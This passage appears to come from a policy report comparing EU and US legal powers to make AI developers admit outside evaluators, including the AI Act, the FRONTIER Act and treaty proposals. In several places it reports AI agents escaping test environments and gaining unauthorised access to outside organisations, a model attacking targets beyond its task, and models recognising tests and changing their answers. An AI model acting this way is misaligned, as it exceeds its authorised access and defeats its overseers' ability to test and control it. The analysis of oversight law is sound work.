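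The Commission can do all of this over a network, so it can test a Californian model from Brussels. Neither Articles 91 to 94 nor the implementing regulation gives it the power to enter a laboratory, and it could not lawfully force its way into one in California. It needs that power much less to test a model it knows about than inspectors do at the rotor-tube factory, which they have to visit.

A dishonest company could give evaluators in Brussels a different model from the one its customers use, or fail to mention a more capable model. Evaluators testing over a remote connection could not easily detect either. Access to the hosting infrastructure would help them detect a substituted model. The problem of an undisclosed model resembles the IAEA's difficulty with undeclared work in Iraq.

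### Who the experts are and what protects the developer

The Commission can choose experts from its scientific panel, from a list it draws up after a public call, or through ordinary procurement. Before appointing an expert, it checks for shared ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI company, and for contracts with such companies over at least the previous 12 months. It also considers whether the expert has been appointed to evaluate models for the Commission before. Because the same few organisations test models for most of the large developers, this strict screening may rule out some of the people who know the models best.

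These checks cover ties to companies but not ties to a government, which are what would worry an American developer most about a foreign evaluator. The developer may send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert, but it has no veto, and its home government has no part in the procedure. The United States can reject OPCW inspectors it distrusts and sends its own officials with those it accepts, but the AI Act gives it neither right.

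Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment, and the Commission may dismiss an expert who does not. The implementing regulation provides no compensation for a developer whose model weights leak during an evaluation. The developer would have to rely on the EU's general liability for damage that its institutions cause, and prove where the leak came from.

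Article 94 adds procedural rights from an older EU regulation on product safety checks. These rights apply where the Act has no more specific ones, according to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces. Under the older regulation, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In an emergency, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

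### Fines and the European market

Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access to its model, ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

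Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to take steps to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

These provisions work much like a licence condition, except that the developer gives access to keep selling in Europe rather than to keep a licence. A company that does not care about European sales has little to lose by refusing. The NRC can shut down an American reactor that refuses inspectors, but the Commission can stop only European sales, and the developer can go on training and selling its models elsewhere. A recall would also achieve little if the developer had already published the model's weights, because anyone who had downloaded them could keep using them.

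The word "request" in Article 93 leaves some doubt about how the Commission would force a model off the market. A company that ignores the request can be fined, but the article does not expressly empower the Commission to block the model. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting amounts, but it empowers the Commission only to impose fines. The American law of 2006 is clearer about continued refusal, because it treats each further day as a new violation.

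In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of an infringement. A developer might challenge this in court by arguing that a regulation meant to settle procedure cannot create a power to ban models if the Act does not state one.

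### A Californian developer refuses

Suppose the scientific panel warns that a model on sale in Europe can help amateurs attack power grids. The AI Office asks the Californian developer for its safety tests, and the developer sends a summary. After consulting the board, the Commission orders the developer to provide access to the model without its filters within three weeks. The developer refuses, saying the risk of a leak is too great.

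The Commission can fine a developer but cannot send the police. Before imposing a fine, it must open proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and its outside lawyers can read the Commission's file under confidentiality terms. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In *Patel*, the US Supreme Court required an opportunity for review by a neutral decision-maker before any penalty. Under the AI Act, the Commission demands access, hears the objection and sets the fine, and a neutral judge can review the fine afterwards. A developer can seek an earlier ruling by asking the EU courts to annul the access decision. But under ordinary EU law, bringing a case does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it, unlike under the Euratom rule that protected the Lingen company.

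The procedure would take months, and the model might already be helping attackers. A temporary ban would be faster. The company's refusal to allow the test might count as preliminary evidence of an infringement, but the Commission would also have to show an urgent risk of serious damage. The test was supposed to provide evidence of that risk, so without it the Commission would probably have to rely on the panel's warning.

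### Models that never reach the European market

The Act covers foreign companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of making a model available as supplying it for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A developer that supplies no models in the EU therefore has little reason to obey the Act. If a developer supplies an older model there but offers its newest only to American customers, it remains answerable for the older model, but the Commission would have weak grounds for demanding the newest.

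This weakens the EU's leverage where it is most needed. A company might lose very little by keeping a dangerous, specialised model out of Europe for a year, especially if it planned to sell the model to only a few customers.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The definition of a general-purpose model, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 in the Act's preamble also excludes a developer's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a product on sale in Europe might not qualify for that exclusion, because the product depends on it.

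The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke out of tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September, and legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend.

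Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the Act's lead negotiator, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

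The lawmakers' reading of the definition is plainer. The Commission can point out that some duties begin before release, since companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. This suggests that OpenAI treated the Act as relevant, though a cautious company might notify the EU without accepting that it had to. Even on the Commission's reading, the power depends on a loss of control, so the Commission could demand access after an accident but not to prevent one.

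### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a new 60-member scientific panel and a separate lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, supported the AI Office.

The first formal requests for information went out later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents AI developers in the EU and saw the process from their side.

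The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer that treated them as optional would be taking a considerable risk. According to Mondaq, a simple request carries no duty to reply when it concerns certain AI systems, meaning products built on models. For models, however, the developer "shall supply" the information under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

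Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had questioned about ten companies on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting says the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

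That finding matters because insufficient information is also the first ground for an evaluation under Article 92. On 11 September, Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But no Article 92 evaluation, refusal of access or fine is widely known. The Commission says that several developers have answered its questions, but it does not name them.

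It may not yet be ready to do much more. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the news site Heise, reported that the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test models itself. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers far too few. To use a legal right to see a model's weights, a regulator also needs a safe place to examine them and staff who know what to look for.

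### The American government's part

No developer has publicly brought a legal challenge to the evaluation rules, and most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Stronger resistance may come from the US government, because President Trump opposes regulating the industry and earlier EU investigations of American technology companies have already caused anger in Washington.

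A developer's home government can obstruct foreign testing, as an American export restriction has shown. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, the US government had sharply limited the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test the model. The article also carried AFP's reporting, in which an EU official said the same thing could happen again. ENISA was negotiating for access, not using the AI Office's power to compel it, so the case does not show what would happen if an Article 92 order conflicted with an American one. A developer under both orders would have to break one, and a company in California would find the American one harder to defy.

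## US AI laws and bills: who must be let in

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires AI developers to admit outside evaluators. Several bills would change that. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and the largest developers already admit some outsiders voluntarily.

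### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, and to "very large" ones, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a company that learned to train a dangerous model cheaply would escape the rules.

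A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of causing a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

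| | Annual auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | A third party with experience of frontier model safety, without a licence | A licensed private body |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, from the licensed bodies |
| What they may see | Records, staff, systems and other information they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents | Unredacted material, records, staff, systems and other information they reasonably need |
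| What limits the developer may set | Security rules, including bans on notes and copies and a requirement to read documents on site | Reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect business secrets |
| How often they report | Every year | At least every six months |
| Maximum fine for refusing access | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

Neither access clause mentions model weights, source code or a version of the model without its safety filters. "Systems" and "all other information" are broad, and a court would probably read them to include anything an evaluator needs for a serious test. But the bill's section on state laws lists weights, training data and source code, so a developer could argue that Congress deliberately left them out of the access clauses. The EU's implementing regulation avoids this argument by naming source code and weights.

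A developer has more freedom to restrict an auditor's access than an IVO's. It could make an auditor read everything in a locked room without taking notes, and the clause does not require such rules to be reasonable. Rules for an IVO must be reasonable, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it saw. That report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.

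The bill is less clear about how much of an auditor's report the government sees. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a redacted copy on request. Another requires a developer that publishes a redacted report to send the Under Secretary the full version. Together, they seem to give the Under Secretary the full report and the Attorney General only the redacted one, which may be a drafting error.

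The rule for IVO reports is simpler. The developer and the IVO must show both officials the unredacted report and the supporting material on request. Violating this duty does not carry a fine, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to comply.

### When a developer refuses an IVO

A very large developer might let its IVO read documents and interview staff but refuse to let it test a model that only the company's own engineers use. The bill expressly covers risks from internal use, so the developer could not justify the refusal by saying the model was never put on sale. It would have to argue that the test is not reasonably necessary.

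The IVO cannot settle that argument. It can record the limit in its report and refer the violation to the Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who have signed up to receive such referrals. One of them would have to sue before a court could fine the company up to $1 million for each day of refusal or order it to allow the test.

A refusal lasting 100 days could therefore cost $100 million. That is 0.5% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, while the EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover. The court order is the stronger threat, as it was for a rotor-tube manufacturer under the Act of 2006. The procedure also fits American constitutional law well, because a judge hears the developer's case before the developer pays anything.

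### What federal officials could do themselves

The bill would not let federal officials enter a developer's premises, test its models or issue subpoenas. Officials would depend on reports, most of them from private bodies the developer hires. The Under Secretary could issue regulations requiring more information in the reports, and could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a model had escaped its developer's control.

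Read literally, the wording on extra assessments and access could let the Under Secretary send in an IVO that the developer had not chosen, which the sponsors may not have intended. The Under Secretary may require the developer to obtain an extra assessment, or may require "a licensed IVO" to prepare one. The access clause requires a very large developer to admit "an IVO", without specifying that it must be the one the developer retained. A developer would answer that the rest of the section assumes a contract between the developer and the IVO.

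The power to stop a model is far stronger than the power to examine it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last 45 days. During that time, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, although the developer could ask the department for a quick hearing. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

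Refusing an IVO is not a ground for such an order. The Secretary would need reasons to think the model was dangerous, and an IVO that had seen little of the model might not be able to provide them. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill also does not create a licence that the government could take away. A large developer may not develop or run a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no ground for rejecting a complete statement, and a company that files none pays only $10,000 a day. Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI developer that turned inspectors away could not lose its right to operate under this bill.

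The duty to retain an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has capacity for a client. The bill requires the licensing rules to be written within 180 days of enactment but sets no deadline for granting a licence. An Under Secretary who disliked the scheme, or who found no applicant good enough, could therefore postpone the duty indefinitely.

### The state laws and the plan to override them

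California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also say in their report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the law, but the law gives evaluators no claim against a developer that turns them away.

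*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi expects California to need a stronger system of outside evaluation and credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Illinois's law is SB 315.

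Two other California measures deal mainly with evaluators. In the versions debated in 2025, SB 813 provided for state-recognised private verification bodies that developers could choose to use, and AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Measures like these can make evaluators more credible, but evaluators still need the developer's permission to come in.

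The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reports. "New" could mean obligations that states create after the federal law, which would leave SB 53 standing, or any obligation that the federal law does not contain. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office supports the wider reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. States would also lose the power to make a developer hand its weights to an evaluator, which the federal bill does not clearly require.

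### Rival proposals in Congress

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been circulating its own bill. Politico reported this on 16 October, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

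Only the Commerce Department could then act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act alone and defend the decision afterwards. Having a judge decide first protects developers better, but it delays action against a model that is already doing harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

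The draft may cover more companies than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's June policy framework, on which the draft builds, covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A young company with few customers would therefore be covered if it spent enough on research. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would not need an IVO until its revenue over three years passed $5 billion. Neither the law firm nor the news agency mentions a penalty for turning an evaluator away, so it is unclear what a company would face for refusing under Anthropic's draft.

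The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes another Senate draft on catastrophic risks to Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state laws. A duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, does not require a company to let anyone into its laboratory before an accident, although people who sue afterwards can demand documents. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled and that senators might not be able to introduce a bill before the November election.

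The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give access to the government itself through a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and supply what the department requests, which may include code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day, which is the most a court could impose for refusing access under the FRONTIER Act. The bill comes closer than the others to a nuclear licence condition, because permission to release a model depends on cooperation with the inspecting body.

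Other members of Congress have published plans without bill texts:

- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would make developers give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Independent audits would come before release.
- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says it brings in "an outside set of eyes", and Jacobs promises civil penalties and room for stricter state laws.
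- Senator Mark Warner has used the same name, SAFE AI Act, for a plan under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would lead the testing of models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it.
- Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would have to prove their safety in government testing facilities. A developer that refused the test would have no right to release the system.

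Any of these bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Thune will no longer be Senate majority leader. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, may return as its chair.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other, Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits of work in which AI systems help build new models. President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI development, can veto any bill Congress passes.

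### What developers allow voluntarily

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. The risk of embarrassment, and perhaps of the president's anger, may give the companies some reason not to dismiss their auditors.

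Some developers have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a long period instead of visiting for a single test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in the 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Embedded evaluators can learn about unannounced models that a visiting evaluator would not know to ask about. However, the company chooses the evaluators and can end the arrangement.

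Four days after Amodei's essay, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called such commitments a step forward but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups wanted audits to be mandatory and independent.

The US government's own testing also depends on agreements with developers. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff get access by contract, so a developer can decline to renew.

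The British government's evaluators also depend on companies agreeing to let them in. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, even from a British company, but in 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. With OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks off, the model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs.

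That is deep access for a foreign government, and few compulsory schemes would obtain more. Developers have reasons to grant it, since the institute has skilled staff, its findings help them fix faults, and a good relationship may ward off stricter laws. These reasons are weakest when a developer is in a hurry to release a model or suspects it would do badly, which is when an outside test is most useful.

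### Who pays the evaluators, and how developers treat them

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer selects and pays both the auditor and the IVO, which gives them a reason to keep the developer happy. The bill partly addresses this for auditors by barring the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and by barring payments that depend on the findings. For IVOs, it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who must require IVOs to disclose their funding sources.

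But the bill also gives IVOs a business reason to report problems. An IVO loses its licence if a model it has approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This incentive is weaker than it looks, because a catastrophe may never happen, while the IVO always has to win its next contract.

Nothing in the bill stops a developer from replacing an IVO whose reports it dislikes. The Under Secretary could address this by regulation, and would notice a change because the developer must name its IVO in its own reports. A minimum term of appointment, or a requirement that the government approve dismissals, would be a stronger safeguard.

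Congress could also charge developers a fee and let an official assign the evaluator, so that developers would pay for the evaluation but not choose who does it. The bill already charges large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the register. If officials assigned evaluators, they may know less than developers about who is competent, and a slow department would delay tests. Developers would also object more to an evaluator the government assigned than to one they hired. The IAEA pays for its own routine inspections, so it does not depend on payments from the companies it inspects, but its budget comes from governments that agreed on a treaty.

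Evaluators have complained about their treatment as well as their pay. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, noted in 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), argued that companies' terms of service discourage independent research, because researchers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour can lose their accounts or face legal action. They asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. A company can fairly reply that it cannot always tell a researcher from an attacker, but a licence or register of evaluators would help.

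The phrase "timely access" in the FRONTIER Act would give an IVO grounds to complain if a developer handed over a model two days before release, though the bill sets no minimum period for tests. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe that a model causes, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organisations would accept the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But the protection would prevent victims of a careless assessment from recovering anything from the assessor.

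Finding independent people is also difficult. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since gone to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on the number of IVOs and whether they are independent of the industry. Even a fully independent evaluator may lack reliable tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. That weakens the case for relying on any single evaluator, but it also means that evaluators need more time and deeper access.

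### Whether any measure admits a foreign evaluator

None of these US laws and bills requires a developer to admit an evaluator from another country or an international body. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give its powers to a US department. Cantwell wants the US to share standards and information with allies and to have an emergency line to China, but sharing test results is a much smaller step than admitting foreign testers.

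The FRONTIER Act does not mention foreign evaluators, which leaves some room for them. An IVO must operate in "interstate or foreign commerce" and be independent of the AI industry, but the bill does not require it to be American or independent of governments. Under this wording, a British company could apply for a licence, and so could a body funded by several governments. The Under Secretary might refuse the licence on other grounds under the regulations, and a developer could hire a different IVO.

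Foreign organisations could also take part as subcontractors. An IVO may pass part of an assessment to an organisation with special expertise, as long as the IVO remains responsible for the result and follows the rules on conflicts and confidentiality. An American IVO could in principle bring in the UK AI Security Institute to test a model's cyberattack skills. The Under Secretary would decide whether a government institute that works closely with developers counts as independent of the industry.

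A developer that objected to foreign testers would have limited grounds. It may restrict an annual auditor to protect US national security, but the clause on IVOs allows restrictions only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The drafters were probably not thinking of foreign testers, or they would surely have added something like the national security exclusion in the US Additional Protocol.

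The ownership rules don't mention nationality either. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more. The government would see from the list that a foreign fund owned part of a developer, but the bill attaches no consequence to foreign ownership and places no limits on foreign staff at developers or IVOs.

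Export controls could block a foreign evaluator whatever the bill allowed. According to The News International, Anthropic said that US export rules had forced it to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, and that the government lifted the restriction on 30 June. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but its definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. The Act's limit on officials would therefore probably not cover an export order that kept a model from testers in London, and a developer that wanted to admit them would have to obey the order.

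## What a US law admitting foreign evaluators to AI developers would have to say

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would put foreign inspectors inside American AI companies, but none includes the US statute that would require companies to admit them. The nuclear and chemical laws already contain most of the clauses such a statute would need.

### What the treaty proposals ask of companies

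The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building such a system. Companies could not train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the company's government would have to report the run to the coalition's technical body and give the body's staff access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site.

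The draft treaty would also require anyone whose chips have more total computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a declared building. Inspectors and cameras there could check what the owner used them for. Private companies could still own large data centres. American and Chinese auditors would also work inside some organisations, including former AI research companies.

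The draft leaves each state to impose these duties on its own companies. A state must not permit a banned training run within its jurisdiction, and it must give a national agency the power to punish banned research, changing its statutes where necessary. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the chemical weapons statute of 1998 and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They suggest the government could also take chips for public use and compensate the owners. They do not say what an official should do when an owner keeps the inspectors out.

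Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national law. Each country would require its developers to report their largest training runs in advance and share the results of safety tests. Later it might require approval before training, audits of data centres and independent tests before release. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. National regulators would deal with developers that did not comply, and a government could refuse them chips.

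*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys what inspectors could check. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. A data centre could also keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun part of that work to check the register. Scher and Thiergart say that most of their methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. They assume that governments will play a large part in AI development, so they say little about private owners who refuse inspection. They do note that many of the methods would also suit domestic regulation.

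### Whether inspectors would have anything to count

IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that inspectors would have nothing equivalent to measure in AI capabilities. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it cannot prove that the model can't. An inspector can measure uranium without being as capable as the plant's engineers, but an evaluator may need to match a model's abilities to judge them. Some models also recognise tests, with up to 80% accuracy according to Rost, and change their answers.

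The usual reply is that inspectors can count chips. Belfield points out that training the largest models requires huge, visible buildings and that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Only one to three firms carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24, so a large forbidden run on so few chips in an undeclared building would be slow.

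That reply works for a limit on training, but counting chips does not show whether a finished model is dangerous. The reply also depends on large models continuing to need many chips. Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed this. Scher and colleagues would ban doing, teaching or publishing research that sharply reduces the computing power needed, which would burden companies and universities far more than inspections would.

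An access statute can be useful even if, as critics object, tests never prove a model safe, because a government can act when an evaluator finds a dangerous ability. Nuclear inspections could not prove the absence of danger either, as the undeclared work at Tuwaitha in Iraq showed. The statute should give evaluators access to training records, and sometimes the weights, because a model may behave well only while someone is testing it. It should also bar developers from using a passed test as a legal defence if the model later does harm.

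### The companies and the agreement

Congress could take its definition of a covered developer from the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill. The bill counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as well as the original run, and it adds the revenue of affiliated companies to the developer's own, so a company could not avoid coverage by splitting up either one. But a statute for foreign evaluators has to cover every company that the international agreement covers. If a treaty set its threshold at 10^24 operations and the law started at 10^26, the United States could not keep its promise. The Act of 2006 avoids this mismatch by referring to the places that the Additional Protocol covers instead of defining them itself.

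The statute also has to cover the companies that own the computers, because developers often rent computing power and an order against a developer would not give evaluators access to a data centre owned by another company. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing services. Covering all three also makes sense in a law on access, since the data centre's owner may be the only one who can show that a hidden training run took place.

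The statutes of 1998 and 2006 each carry out a treaty, and the government must state in its affidavit that the treaty is in force. No AI treaty exists. Congress does not strictly need one, because it can regulate AI companies through its power over interstate and foreign commerce, on which the FRONTIER Act relies. A judge still needs a document that sets out what evaluators may do and why. The statute could do this itself and let the president list the foreign bodies that qualify. It could sensibly require the other country to admit American evaluators to its own developers, to protect American developers' secrets as strictly as American law does, and to accept that the listing ends if it stops doing either.

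If Congress were implementing a treaty like the MIRI draft, the deadline for inspections would be a serious problem. The draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site after the coalition's council calls for a challenge inspection. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, its article on these inspections makes no allowance for a country's constitutional limits on searches. The United States would have some protection because it has a seat on the council, which acts only by consensus, so it could withhold its agreement until a judge had signed a warrant. Britain or Japan would have no such protection unless they joined the council.

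The draft would also let officials from any member country inspect people and vehicles leaving the site during those 24 hours. An American court would probably not let Chinese officials search an engineer's car on the treaty's authority alone. Congress exempted employees' cars from chemical weapons inspections, and it would presumably want the same exemption in an AI law.

### Authorising the evaluators

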